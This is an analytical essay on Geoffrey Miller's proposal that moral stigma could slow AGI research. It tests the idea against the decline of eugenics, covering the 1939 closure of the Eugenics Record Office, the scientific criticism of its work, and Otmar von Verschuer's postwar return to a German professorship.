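# Could social stigma shrink AGI research to a marginal field? The evidence from the decline of eugenics

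## The claim that stigma could empty a field of research

Eugenics was the study and promotion of improving human heredity by influencing who has children. In the early twentieth century it had laboratories, learned societies, university courses and sterilization laws. After the Second World War its name became a term of abuse, and hardly any scientist today would call themselves a eugenicist. Some opponents of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, think that eugenics declined because society came to regard it as evil, and that AI research could decline the same way.

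Geoffrey Miller, an American evolutionary psychologist, argued at length in a May 2023 essay that if AI research became as disreputable as eugenics or white nationalism, anyone sensitive to social pressure would largely abandon it, and AGI would not arrive for a long time. The physicist Anthony Aguirre briefly cites the same history in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), listing eugenics with human cloning, heritable genetic engineering and advanced bioweapons as technologies that humanity chose not to develop or stopped advancing. Aguirre proposes a legal limit on the computation used to train and run AI, while Miller favors stigma, which he thinks could slow AI more than any law.

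AGI would match or surpass people at nearly all tasks, unlike the narrow programs that beat them at chess or Go. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic set out to build it, Aguirre notes, and Meta and xAI later adopted much the same aim. Frontier AI research aims to build the most capable general models, whether or not the builders call it AGI research. This work needs a great deal of hardware. Aguirre estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 10^25 arithmetic operations, and that the largest training runs had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years. Miller's argument starts from this dependence on hardware, since other people can refuse to supply what the field needs.

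### What Miller thinks stigma would cut off

Stigma is a mark of disgrace that leads others to avoid or exclude a person, a field or a word. The sociologist Erving Goffman, in *Stigma* (1963), defined it as "an attribute that is deeply discrediting", but added that the discredit depends on what an audience expects of a person, so an attribute that disgraces one person can seem normal in another. Goffman wrote about individuals, such as people with disabilities, former prisoners and members of despised groups. The historian Edmund Ramsden, in *Confronting the Stigma of Perfection* (2006), applied the idea to sciences, particularly eugenics.

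Miller wrote for a competition in which Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, asked how likely AGI was by January 2043. He argued that forecasters assume technical difficulty determines when AGI will arrive, and that talent, money and hardware will keep growing. He expected a moral backlash to interrupt that growth. Professionals who lost their jobs to AI would have the education and free time to organize, and sexual uses of AI and killings with hacked cars or drones would provoke outrage. He predicted a peaceful movement and took no position in the essay on whether it would be good. He later urged people to stigmatize AGI developers in *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize...*, alongside a wider campaign against the AI laboratories.

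**Talent.** A moral stigma lowers the prestige of a career and also leads the public to see the work as evil and the people who do it as tainted. Miller imagines spouses, parents, friends and landlords turning away from AI researchers. Researchers could easily leave the field, because their skills are in demand in computer games, cybersecurity and cryptocurrency. He adds that AI researchers are used to admiration and high pay, and lack the resilience that researchers in long-controversial subjects such as intelligence have developed.

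That last step is open to doubt. Goffman describes people who are unmoved by the stigma they bear, each "insulated by his alienation, protected by identity beliefs of his own". A researcher who expects AI to cure diseases, and lives and works among colleagues who expect the same, may fit that description without decades of practice. Miller's prediction applies to researchers who share the public's judgment or need its approval, and nobody knew in 2023 how much of the field they made up.

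Miller thinks a stigmatized AI industry would lose investors. Many investors screen companies by environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria, which he thinks the industry would fail. Family offices, which manage the wealth of rich families across generations, would not want to back something that might kill the families' descendants. If Microsoft or Google owned or housed a stigmatized laboratory, he expects the stigma to spread to the parent company. Its shares would fall, short sellers would join in, and it would have to shut the laboratory, sell it or face a takeover. Miller's examples of industries that investors already avoid are weapons, alcohol, tobacco, pornography and gambling. These examples don't support his argument well, since all five industries are still large and investors without moral objections bought the shares that others sold.

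**Suppliers.** The stigma would also spread to AI companies' suppliers. These companies buy chips, cloud computing, office space, legal advice, accounting, banking, recruitment, catering and cleaning, and any of the firms that provide them might withdraw to protect its own name. Goffman gives this argument partial support. He observed that disgrace spreads from a stigmatized person to close associates, which he called courtesy stigma, and that people avoid or end such relationships because of it. But he also observed that the trouble spreads "in waves, but of diminishing intensity". A chip maker or a bank is several steps removed from the researchers the public blames, and sells to thousands of other customers. On Goffman's account, suppliers should therefore face less pressure than the laboratories themselves, but Miller's argument depends on the pressure being nearly as strong.

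Miller argues that governments seldom ban something until the public already condemns it. Horror at mustard gas in the First World War helped bring about bans on chemical weapons, and disgust at human cloning in the 1990s helped bring about bans on cloning. Conversely, American states legalized cannabis as its stigma faded. Once people condemned AGI, they would also help enforce a ban by reporting colleagues and neighbours who worked on it. Prosecutors might not need new statutes if they could use existing laws against reckless endangerment. This order of events is plausible, though the chemical weapons case moved more slowly than Miller suggests. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade only their use, and states did not agree on a general ban on making and stockpiling them until the convention of 1993.

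An early critic, in the online exchange *Are there other technologies besides AGI...*, raised an objection that applies to all four. The critic argued that AI brings rewards quickly, so even a large backlash might not produce coordinated action, and that researchers can do AI work in private more easily than work that needs nuclear materials, human subjects or a high-security biological laboratory. Miller replied that stigma had already slowed whole fields, including behavior genetics. The privacy argument is weaker for frontier AI than for AI in general, because training runs on the scale Aguirre describes need large, conspicuous data centres. The argument about quick rewards is harder to answer, because eugenics promised benefits over generations and no company's revenue depended on it.

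### Eugenics up to the Nazi period

The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, in a footnote to his *Inquiries into Human Faculty and Its Development*. The statistician Karl Pearson reprints the note in his *Life of Francis Galton*. Galton wanted "a brief word to express the science of improving stock", and took it from the Greek for "good in stock". He counted as eugenics any influence that gave "the more suitable races or strains of blood" a better chance of prevailing. From the beginning, eugenics ranked human groups and was a programme for changing populations as well as a set of claims about heredity. It also met moral objections from the beginning. Pearson records that the book angered theologians and drew a thoroughly hostile review in the *Guardian*, but the field still grew for the next forty years.

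Eugenics grew in several countries. In Germany, Alfred Ploetz coined the term "racial hygiene", the usual German name for eugenics before 1945. He started a journal for it in 1904 and a society in 1905, according to the timeline in the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Eugenics*. The biologist Charles Davenport opened the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, in 1910, with money from the philanthropist Mary Harriman and the cereal manufacturer John Harvey Kellogg. Its staff sent questionnaires to families, drew up pedigrees and trained fieldworkers to collect data on traits such as "feeblemindedness" and alcoholism. More than 400 people attended the First International Eugenics Congress in London in 1912, including Winston Churchill and Alexander Graham Bell.

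American universities took up eugenics after 1914. In *Eugenics Popularization*, Steve Selden counts 376 college courses that covered it by 1928, with about 20,000 students, and names Harvard, Columbia, Cornell and Brown among the universities that listed such courses. An analysis of high-school science textbooks from 1914 to 1948 found that most presented eugenics as legitimate science.

Eugenics also shaped American law. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907. Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office testified to Congress about the supposed criminality of immigrants from outside northern Europe, and the immigration act of 1924 set quotas on southern and eastern Europeans and barred Asians. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court voted eight to one to let Virginia sterilize Carrie Buck, an institutionalized young woman whom officials had labelled feebleminded.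 By the 1930s, more than 30 states had sterilization laws, and more than 60,000 people were sterilized under them, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute.

Eugenics was directly linked to Nazi policy. On 14 July 1933 the Nazi regime enacted a compulsory sterilization law, which its drafters adapted from a 1932 proposal by Prussian health officials for voluntary sterilization, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. The law named nine conditions, including schizophrenia, epilepsy and severe alcoholism. Special courts of doctors and lawyers loyal to the regime decided the cases. About 400,000 people were sterilized, according to the introduction to German History in Documents and Images' *Law for the Prevention of Offspring with Hereditary Diseases* (1933). Eugenic theory was also the basis for the secret "euthanasia" programme T4, in which the regime killed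 an estimated 250,000 institutionalized patients, according to the Holocaust Encyclopedia article that the Jewish Virtual Library reprints.

### Disgrace and error

A science can lose its standing through moral stigma, when people think it wicked, or through scientific discredit, when they think it false or unproductive. Miller's analogy holds only if moral stigma caused the decline of eugenics. Frontier AI research produces systems that work, and its opponents object to it largely for that reason. If eugenics declined because geneticists found its claims false, we can learn little from it about how stigma would affect a field whose methods succeed.

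Scientific criticism of eugenics came early. The biologist Raymond Pearl, who had attended the 1912 congress, complained in 1927 of "a mingled mess of ill-grounded and uncritical sociology, economics, anthropology, and politics". Ramsden quotes him alongside two British critics, and their objections show how hard it is to separate scientific from moral discredit. Lancelot Hogben, a working scientist, made a moral complaint in 1931 when he wrote that the public now identified the word "eugenics" with antisemitism, colour prejudice and snobbery. J. B. S. Haldane worried in 1938 that applying scanty knowledge too soon would discredit genetics itself. All three wrote before the world knew the extent of the Nazi crimes. In Ramsden's account, the moral stigma deepened in the 1940s, when the scientific dispute was already well under way. Selden goes further, writing that eugenics "was rejected on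 scientific grounds".

Scientists often exclude rival fields from science themselves. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term boundary work for their efforts to establish their own field as legitimate by declaring something else illegitimate. One of his cases is phrenology, the doctrine that bumps on the skull reveal the faculties of the mind. In Edinburgh in the early 1800s, much of the public regarded the phrenologist George Combe as a scientist. The city's anatomists and their allies argued that he had religious and political ambitions, that his theories were too vague to test, and that he appealed to public opinion rather than to experts. When the philosopher William Hamilton measured the cerebellum and found the opposite of what Combe had predicted, Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science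 and did not deal in exact quantities.

The anatomists wanted to protect their authority from phrenology, and they won. Combe failed to get the chair of logic at Edinburgh University. The Edinburgh School of Arts closed its lecture halls to phrenologists, the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely allowed debate on their questions, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused them a section. Yet physiological psychologists adopted some ideas from Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, while still excluding Combe.

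Moral disgust played little part in the exclusion of phrenology. The people who shut it out controlled university chairs, lecture halls and learned societies, and they had scientific arguments against it. Boundary work can also protect a field. Gieryn describes how a US National Academy of Sciences panel argued against secrecy rules for university research in 1982 by distinguishing the production of knowledge from the uses others make of it. AI researchers could similarly distinguish themselves from people who misuse their models.

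### What would count as a marginal field

A marginal field has few institutions, little money, few recruits, little output and low standing. These can change independently, so each needs its own measurement. Institutions are laboratories, departments, societies and journals. Money means grants, endowments and investment. Recruits need to be counted as well as departures, because a field can keep its professors for decades after students stop coming. Output means studies, pedigrees and sterilizations for eugenics, and more capable models for AI. Standing is whether universities, courts, governments and the press treat the field's members as experts. Output matters most for Miller's claim, because he predicts a delay to AGI, and a field could lose a good deal of standing without slowing down.

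Anyone who attributes a loss that eugenics suffered to stigma needs to establish first that the loss happened, and then when. The date can rule out some causes. The Third International Eugenics Congress, in 1932, drew fewer than 100 delegates, compared with more than 400 at the first congress in 1912. Horror at Nazi policy cannot explain that fall, because Hitler had not yet taken power, but scientific criticism or the cost of crossing the Atlantic during the Depression might. Even where the date fits, there should be evidence that stigma was the cause, preferably in what funders, editors and officials wrote when they made the decision. A foundation might close a laboratory out of shame or because its work was poor, and the closure alone is not enough to tell which.

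The work may also have gone on under another name. When a successor field takes over an older field's people, money, data or questions, the older field can seem to have collapsed even though its work continues. Goffman noticed that those who speak for a stigmatized group typically ask the public to use "a softer social label". Lionel Penrose, a geneticist and the Galton Professor of Eugenics at University College London, did much the same for his science. In 1961 he complained that the "stigma of eugenics" was hampering human genetics and asked the college to rename his chair. By then, as Ramsden recounts, he had renamed the laboratory's journal from the *Annals of Eugenics* to the *Annals of Human Genetics*. That change would reduce a count of journals with "eugenics" in the title by one, although the journal went on publishing.

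## The Eugenics Record Office, closed by its funder in 1939

The Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, the main eugenics laboratory in the United States, closed on 31 December 1939. Americans had known about the German sterilization law for six years, but their country was still at peace. The T4 killings had only just begun, in secret, so revulsion at the worst Nazi crimes cannot have closed the office.

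### Harriman's money and Carnegie's control

Mary Harriman paid for the Eugenics Record Office's 80-acre farm, near the biological research station that Charles Davenport already ran at Cold Spring Harbor, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Eugenics Record Office Collection*. The station belonged to the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research organization that Andrew Carnegie had founded in 1902. The office passed to the Carnegie Institution on 1 January 1918. Harriman gave a $500,000 endowment with it, according to the office's own notes in the DNA Learning Center's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office (2)*. The endowment went to the Institution, so the office had no money of its own. In 1921 the Institution combined the office and the station in a Department of Genetics under Davenport, and Harry Laughlin continued to run the office.

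The office trained 258 field workers between 1910 and 1924, according to Arizona State University's *The Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1910–1939)*. Many were women with biology degrees, and eugenics was one of the few careers open to them. Some later worked in hospitals, asylums and other state institutions.

When the office closed, its staff calculated that it had cost a little over $1 million gross over 29 years, according to the DNA Learning Center's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office (6)*. They divided this into four roughly equal parts: land and buildings, the archives, the Harriman endowment and research. They counted only the research as money spent, at a net cost of $316,472.69, or about $900 a month.

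These figures understate the office's net cost because they count the archives as an asset worth at least a quarter of a million dollars, although Carnegie's own reviewers doubted that the files would ever be useful. Without that asset, the net cost nearly doubles. The figures are also inconsistent, since a quarter of the gross cost is far less than the $500,000 given elsewhere for the endowment. But according to the accounts, the income from Harriman's gift covered nearly all of what Carnegie spent on the office, and if so, Carnegie saved little by closing it.

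### Thirty years of scientific criticism

The first serious attack on the office's science came from other eugenicists. *Eugenics and Modern Biology* (2011), by the historian Garland Allen, describes how David Heron, of Karl Pearson's Galton Laboratory in London, examined American papers on the inheritance of "feeblemindedness" in 1913, including Davenport's. Davenport held that feeblemindedness came from a single recessive gene, which affects only people who inherit it from both parents. When two normal parents had a feebleminded child, the American researchers assumed that both carried the gene and searched the family's past for relatives who might fit the label. Heron also found case descriptions that did not match the tables, and ratios that did not fit the theory they were supposed to confirm. He feared that such work would put eugenics "entirely outside the pale of true science". Heron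 was a eugenicist who wanted to protect the field, and his criticism was boundary work in Gieryn's sense.

Later critics questioned whether the office was studying definite traits. The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan wrote in 1925 that it was extravagant to claim a single gene for feeblemindedness before anyone had settled the condition's limits. He added that families share living conditions as well as genes, so a pedigree cannot separate inheritance from upbringing. Davenport had unintentionally illustrated this problem in 1916 with pedigrees showing the "inheritance" of pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of niacin in the diet. In 1919 he attributed the careers of naval officers to a recessive gene for "thalassophilia", or love of the sea. Herbert Jennings, a zoologist at Johns Hopkins University, argued that the same genes can produce very different results under different conditions,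 and that the idea of one gene for each trait was dead.

Laughlin's evidence to Congress on immigrants and crime had more specific faults. He had divided each nationality's share of the prison population by its share of the general population. Southern and eastern Europeans had ratios well above 1.0, the figure expected if they were no more criminal than anyone else. Joseph Gilman, a professor of business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, criticized the calculation in 1924. Prisoners were mostly young men, and so were many recent immigrants, but Laughlin had not corrected for age or sex. His prison figures dated from 1921 and his population figures from the 1910 census, which missed later arrivals. Prisons in the northeast, where European immigrants were concentrated, had also answered his questionnaire more often than prisons elsewhere. All these faults tended to make immigrants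 look more criminal. Laughlin defended using the older census by arguing that immigrants took time to get into trouble, which addressed only one of Gilman's objections.

Raymond Pearl's 1927 complaint about ill-grounded sociology and politics followed years of more technical criticism. Allen finds that published criticism increased markedly after 1925, when well-known biologists joined in, including Pearl, Hermann Muller and Jennings in the United States and Lancelot Hogben and J. B. S. Haldane in Britain. He suggests that the immigration debates and *Buck v. Bell* provoked the Americans. Ludmerer, in *Genetics and American Society* (1972), likewise writes that geneticists felt obliged to speak out when the misuse of their science became blatant. Earlier doubters had often kept quiet. Morgan resigned from a breeders' committee in 1915 because it claimed more than it could justify, but he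 explained why only in a private letter to Davenport. Biologists had a stronger moral reason to publicize the old scientific errors once governments were using them to justify laws.

The number of scientists who criticized the office is disputed. According to Arizona State University's account, which cites the historian Diane Paul, most American scientists respected the office until the late 1930s, and Morgan and Jennings were exceptions. Allen's longer list of critics is compatible with this, since a dozen prominent opponents could still be a small minority.

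Muller, a future Nobel laureate, presented the argument to eugenicists at their Third International Congress, in New York in August 1932. His paper "The Dominance of Economics over Eugenics" argued that they ignored the effect of environment on intelligence scores and that slums did more than heredity to produce criminals. Only 73 delegates attended the congress, according to Spiro's *Defending the Master Race* (2008). The International Congress of Genetics opened at Cornell University the day after the eugenics congress closed, and drew 562 delegates, 103 of them from abroad. The Depression made travel harder for both groups, so it can't explain why the geneticists' meeting was nearly eight times as large. The *New York Times* compared the two meetings and preferred the geneticists', writing that eugenics seemed to have become "a disguise for race prejudice, ancestor worship and caste snobbery",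 which was a moral judgement more than a scientific one.

Muller still supported the aim of improving human heredity. Kühl (1994), in *The Nazi Connection*, classes him as a socialist eugenicist, one of a group who denied that races differed in worth but wanted "capable" people to have more children and "inferior" people to have fewer. A manifesto that geneticists prepared for their Edinburgh congress in August 1939 condemned racism but expressed the hope of raising the average person nearly to the level of the most gifted. In the 1930s, Pearl refused to sign statements that the anthropologist Franz Boas organized against Nazi racial theory. Scientists could therefore discredit the office's research without thinking eugenics was immoral.

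### How slowly selection removes a recessive gene

Even where one recessive gene did cause a condition, sterilization would have made it less common only slowly. Allen notes that geneticists came to see this clearly with the rise of population genetics, the mathematical study of how gene frequencies change.

Let *q* be the frequency of the recessive gene, meaning its share of all copies of that gene in the population, and let *p* = 1 − *q* be the frequency of the normal version. If people choose partners without regard to the gene, a fraction *p*² of newborns have two normal copies and 2*pq* are healthy carriers with one copy of each kind. The remaining *q*² have two recessive copies and the condition. Now suppose that no affected person ever has children. All the parents of the next generation come from the first two groups, and half of the carriers' copies are recessive, so the new frequency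 is

*q*′ = *pq* / (*p*² + 2*pq*) = *q* / (1 + *q*)

Turning both sides upside down gives 1/*q*′ = 1/*q* + 1. Each generation therefore adds exactly 1 to 1/*q*, and after *t* generations

*q*(*t*) = *q*(0) / (1 + *t*·*q*(0))

For a condition that affects 1 birth in 10,000, *q*(0) is 0.01. That value halves when 1 + 0.01*t* equals 2, which takes 100 generations, or about 2,500 years.

| Generations without affected parents | Frequency of the gene | Affected births per million |
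|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 98 |
| 10 | 0.0091 | 83 |
| 100 | 0.0050 | 25 |

Progress is slow because healthy carriers have nearly all the copies of the recessive gene. About 1 person in 50 is a carrier, or 198 carriers for each person with the condition. Sterilizing everyone with the condition removes only 1 per cent of the copies, and in the 1930s nobody could identify most of the carriers.

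The calculation is less damaging to eugenics when the condition is common. If 1 birth in 100 is affected, *q*(0) is 0.1, the gene's frequency halves in 10 generations, and the number of cases falls by 17 per cent in the first. Someone who believed that feeblemindedness was both common and recessive might have thought that worthwhile. A dominant gene, which has its effect with only one copy, could in principle disappear in a single generation, apart from new mutations. The arithmetic refuted promises to eliminate rare recessive conditions quickly, but the objections about definitions and environment were more fundamental, because they undermined the claim that sterilization would reduce feeblemindedness or crime at all. Morgan argued that social reform would probably help sooner, just as cleaning up the environment had controlled cholera faster than breeding for resistance would have.

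### The 1935 review and the closure

In 1923 Carnegie's president, John Merriam, asked Morgan, Pearl and other geneticists about the work at Cold Spring Harbor, and they told him that most of it was second or third rate and poorly planned. Merriam, a committed supporter of eugenics, kept funding the work. In 1930 a visiting committee that included the geneticist L. C. Dunn criticized the office for relying on its field workers' subjective judgements.

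Accounts of a second review, in 1935, differ. Some popular versions say the reviewers ordered the office to stop work, but Kühl quotes a narrower recommendation, that it "cease from engaging in all forms of propaganda" and stop promoting measures such as sterilization and immigration restriction. The reviewers also wanted the office to cut its ties with *Eugenical News*, the movement's journal, which Laughlin edited. In *Statement on Eugenics Research* (2020), which apologized for the institution's past, Carnegie's president Eric Isaacs said the reviewers had concluded that the research lacked scientific merit. In a harsh passage that Allen quotes, they wrote that hardly anyone had used the office's records in published work and that the office was wasting money on "a futile system for indexing" them. Allen dates this report to 1937 in one place and 1935 in another, but Kühl and Isaacs both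 give 1935 for the review.

The accounts are compatible. The committee thought the records close to worthless and told the office to stop campaigning. But in the recommendations Kühl and Allen describe, it did not tell the office to stop all research, and the office stayed open for another four years.

During those years Laughlin became harder for Carnegie to defend. In May 1936 the University of Heidelberg, by then under Nazi control, offered him an honorary doctorate, which he accepted enthusiastically. *The American Breed* (Lombardo, 2002) reports that the degree honoured him as a pioneer of "race cleansing". He did not attend the ceremony in Germany, officially for lack of time, although Kühl thinks criticism in the American press may also have kept him away. In 1937 he became the first president of the Pioneer Fund, which the textile heir Wickliffe Draper endowed to support research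 on heredity and "race betterment". One of its first projects was distributing *Erbkrank*, a Nazi propaganda film about eugenics.

Laughlin also had epilepsy, a ground for sterilization under the German law. In 1937 he had a seizure at the wheel and drove into Long Island Sound. Davenport, who might have protected him, had retired in 1934.

Merriam stepped down at the end of 1938. According to Spiro, he had put off a decision for a decade by appointing one committee after another. His successor, the engineer Vannevar Bush, forced Laughlin to retire and closed the office within a year. On 1 July 1939 it became the Genetics Record Office, a name it kept for six months. The office's own notes describe "increasing confusion in purpose, budget, and responsibility" under Carnegie, which they trace to the reorganization of 1921.

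### Where the staff and records went

Laughlin went home to Kirksville, Missouri, where he died in 1943. The Department of Genetics continued under Albert Blakeslee and, from 1941, Milislav Demerec. Some eugenic research also continued. The magazine Undark reports that researchers from the office measured the bodies of students at the Tuskegee Institute, a Black college in Alabama, every year from 1932 until 1944. Isaacs also says that Carnegie did not finish winding down its eugenics research until 1944. The Eugenics Research Association, a society closely linked to the office, called a special meeting to rename itself the Association for Research in Human Heredity, according to a notice listed in the Eugenics Archive's *Cold Spring Harbor*.

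The office's files went to human geneticists. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, Carnegie put them in storage and in 1948 gave most of them to the Dight Institute of Human Genetics at the University of Minnesota. The shipment included about 43,500 folders on family traits and more than 10,000 pounds of index cards. The American Philosophical Society's *Eugenics Record Office Records* (2000) dates the transfer to 1944 instead, and says that the institute added ten files on Huntington's chorea, an inherited brain disease. When the institute closed in 1991, the genealogical files went to the Center for Human Genetics and the rest to the society's library in Philadelphia.

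### Why Carnegie closed it

Bush's arrival best explains why the office closed when it did. Carnegie had received damning advice about it in 1923, 1930 and 1935, but the office stayed open each time under a president who believed in eugenics. Bush had no such attachment, and the office closed within a year of his taking over. Its poor research still mattered, because it gave Bush grounds for closure that most geneticists would accept. Allen thinks scientific criticism probably had its greatest effect on foundations such as Carnegie, but finds it unclear how much it contributed to this decision.

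Embarrassment is the cause closest to the stigma that Geoffrey Miller describes, and there is good evidence for it. Spiro writes that Carnegie's directors were increasingly embarrassed by eugenics. Kühl argues that American eugenicists who had praised Nazi policy could no longer distance themselves from it once the public turned against Germany. A funder that drops a disreputable laboratory to protect its own name acts much as Miller predicts. But the 1935 committee had objected to Laughlin's campaigning a year before the Heidelberg degree. It objected to propaganda by a scientific office and did not call sterilization wrong. The German connection added moral disgrace to an office that already had a poor scientific reputation, so we cannot tell from its closure what disgrace would have done to a productive laboratory.

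The office depended on one patron, so Bush's decision to close it was final. He needed no new law or agreement among funders, and the office had no products to sell. By contrast, several rich companies now pay for AI research in the hope of profit. Draper, who was wealthy and untroubled by Laughlin's politics, had put $50,000 into the Pioneer Fund two years earlier, but he did not take over the office.

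## German racial hygienists who became professors of human genetics

Several leading racial hygienists found university posts in Germany after 1945. The best documented of them, Otmar von Verschuer, came to run West Germany's leading institute of human genetics. Moral stigma should have been stronger in Germany than anywhere else, because scientists who had justified Nazi crimes or used the victims for research were looking for work while the Allies publicized the evidence. The Carnegie Institution, by contrast, had closed its eugenics office before the worst of those crimes.

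### Verschuer and the blood from Auschwitz

Verschuer was a physician known for research on twins. He spent much of his career at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Anthropology, Human Heredity and Eugenics in Berlin, part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, a prestigious network of research institutes. The anthropologist Eugen Fischer directed the institute from 1927 until 1942, when Verschuer succeeded him. According to *After the Fall* (Weiss 2010), a study of his postwar career, Verschuer served the regime by giving expert testimony to a court that decided on sterilizations, writing reports on people's racial ancestry, training SS doctors and making public pronouncements on the "Jewish question". Josef Mengele had been his doctoral student.

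Mengele became a camp doctor at Auschwitz in 1943 and sent material from prisoners to Verschuer's institute. The German Research Foundation's *Science and scholarship before and during the war* describes two projects at the institute that the national research funder paid for. One sought a blood test for race, using samples from more than 200 people. The other, by Verschuer's colleague Karin Magnussen, studied the inheritance of eye colour. Mengele sent at least 14 pairs of eyes for this study, which he had removed from members of Sinti families. According to the Foundation, nobody can be certain that Verschuer knew where the blood came from, but the evidence that he must have known is overwhelming. Weiss reports that in 2009 one of Verschuer's daughters said she remembered her parents talking with Mengele at the institute during the war, and her mother running from the room in distress.

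### Exposure and exclusion, 1946 to 1949

In early 1945 Verschuer moved much of the institute's equipment and library to his family's estate, in what became the American zone. The medical faculty at Frankfurt, where he had run an institute of racial hygiene from 1935 to 1942, wanted to rename that institute and bring him back. For a year he expected to return, but on 3 May 1946 the newspaper *Die Neue Zeitung* reported his links with Mengele and Auschwitz. Its information came from Robert Havemann, a Communist chemist who had been in a concentration camp and now headed a rival Kaiser Wilhelm Society in Soviet-controlled Berlin. Havemann called Verschuer a "National Socialist racial fanatic".

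At first Verschuer's colleagues behaved much as Geoffrey Miller would predict. Max Planck and Otto Hahn, the most eminent figures in the Society, gave him no help, and his friend the biochemist Adolf Butenandt told him to give up hope of a post in Tübingen. A commission of scientists concluded that he either was a racial fanatic or, worse, had "sacrificed his true scientific knowledge" to please those in power. Some of its members were hardly neutral, including Havemann and Hermann Muckermann. The Nazis had dismissed Muckermann from the institute in 1933, and he hoped to lead whatever replaced it. Another member, the geneticist Hans Nachtsheim, was a former colleague who thought Verschuer's obedience to the regime had badly compromised him. But Nachtsheim saw no crime in using material from a concentration camp unless Verschuer had known what the camp was for.

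Verschuer was treated more leniently under denazification, the Allied programme for removing Nazis from public life. In November 1946 a tribunal classed him as a "follower", one category short of exoneration, and fined him 600 marks. Officials in Hesse had wanted a quick decision because he was working on tuberculosis, which was then widespread. The state gave him a laboratory and 30,000 marks for that research.

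Havemann protested to the American authorities. In 1947 the Hessian minister of culture, Erwin Stein, barred Verschuer from teaching or doing research in the state. For two years Verschuer depended on the small income his wife earned from religious lessons. He did not hold a university post again until 1951.

### Why his colleagues cleared him

The Frankfurt faculty kept trying, and in November 1948 its dean asked more than thirty foreign scientists about Verschuer's research, character and politics. Twenty-one replied, and the dean counted only three of the letters as negative. One came from Hermann Muller, who had attacked American eugenics in 1932 and now could not "conscientiously recommend" a man who had fitted in so easily with the Nazis. Lionel Penrose, who later had the word "eugenics" removed from the title of his chair, wrote a single paragraph saying he had always thought Verschuer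 a strong supporter of Nazi racial theories, which Penrose considered unscientific. The Swedish geneticist Gunnar Dahlberg called Verschuer opportunistic and ambitious but "hardly an especially bad person".

The British statistician R. A. Fisher wrote the warmest defence. He thought it was more Verschuer's misfortune than his fault that racial theory was part of Nazi ideology, and said that he too would have supported eliminating "manifest defectives". He had already offered Verschuer "something in the nature of a certificate of character" in 1947, according to *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*. Richard Goldschmidt, a Jewish geneticist who had lost his Berlin post in 1935, remembered Verschuer as a fine and sympathetic person, but admitted that he did not really know what Verschuer had done since. The letters are a poor guide to what geneticists in general thought, because the list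 of referees favoured Verschuer, who had earlier asked several of them for testimonials, and most of those who praised him had not looked closely at his record.

The biophysicist Boris Rajewsky, the biologist Max Hartmann, the pharmacologist Wolfgang Heubner and Butenandt met in Stuttgart on 19 September 1949 to reconsider the 1946 verdict on Verschuer. In a thirteen-page memorandum, they credited him with inner opposition to Nazism and dismissed the charge that Mengele had told him the truth about Auschwitz as a "sly, unfounded, and indeed implausible construction". They also asked Verschuer about a phrase he had published in 1941, "complete solution to the Jewish question". He said he had meant it neutrally, and they found that this helped to make his words understandable. He did not mention that he had used the phrase again in a Nazi propaganda publication in 1944, and they apparently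 did not check.

Weiss, following the historian Carola Sachse, explains the memorandum mainly by self-interest. The Max Planck Society had recently succeeded the Kaiser Wilhelm Society and was about to extend across all of West Germany. Hahn, its president, wanted to end the scandal without giving Verschuer an institute, and a university chair elsewhere would do both. Three of the four authors also had reasons to fear scrutiny of their own pasts, and they would look better if Verschuer was judged not to have been a real Nazi. Butenandt had assigned a co-worker to help analyse the Auschwitz blood. Rajewsky had joined the Nazi stormtroopers in 1933 and the party in 1937. Heubner had attended conferences that discussed experiments on prisoners at Dachau and Ravensbrück.

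Weiss also thinks the Cold War helped him. In August 1948 the Soviet Union made the doctrines of Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, its official biology. Weiss argues that this made Western geneticists reluctant to draw attention to their field's Nazi past. This is plausible, but the evidence for self-interest is stronger. The memorandum does not mention Lysenko, and Weiss has no direct evidence that fear of him shaped the foreign letters.

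The Max Planck Society kept Verschuer at a distance, as Goffman's account of how disgrace spreads to associates would predict. But his former colleagues had already worked with him for years, so they protected themselves by making him look less guilty. Miller expects AI researchers' associates to cut ties with them, but the German case suggests that associates who share the blame may defend the researchers instead.

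### Rejected in Frankfurt, appointed in Münster

Verschuer did not get the Frankfurt chair, despite the memorandum. In 1949 the university had brought back Oscar Gans, a Jewish dermatologist who had been forced to emigrate in 1934. Gans said he would take the "necessary steps" if Verschuer became a professor, and the dean withdrew the proposal. The faculty now included a victim of Nazi persecution whose resignation would have caused a scandal, but nothing new had come to light about Verschuer himself.

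Fischer lobbied an old friend on the search commission at Münster and advised the commission to appoint a geneticist rather than an anthropologist. The dean assured the state ministry that Verschuer's research was "above any criticism", and the ministry agreed to waive his CV and list of publications. Verschuer accepted in February 1951 and insisted that the post be called the Chair for Human Genetics. Petermann, Harper and Doetz (2017), in *History of Human Genetics*, report that he brought sixty boxes of material from the Berlin institute. Münster later held the institute's library and records on 5,000 pairs of twins.

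The Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Anthropology never reopened. The Max Planck Society took over Nachtsheim's department but turned down a proposal from Verschuer, the institute's last director, for an institute of human genetics that he would lead. Verschuer had moved to Münster with much of the old institute's equipment and data.

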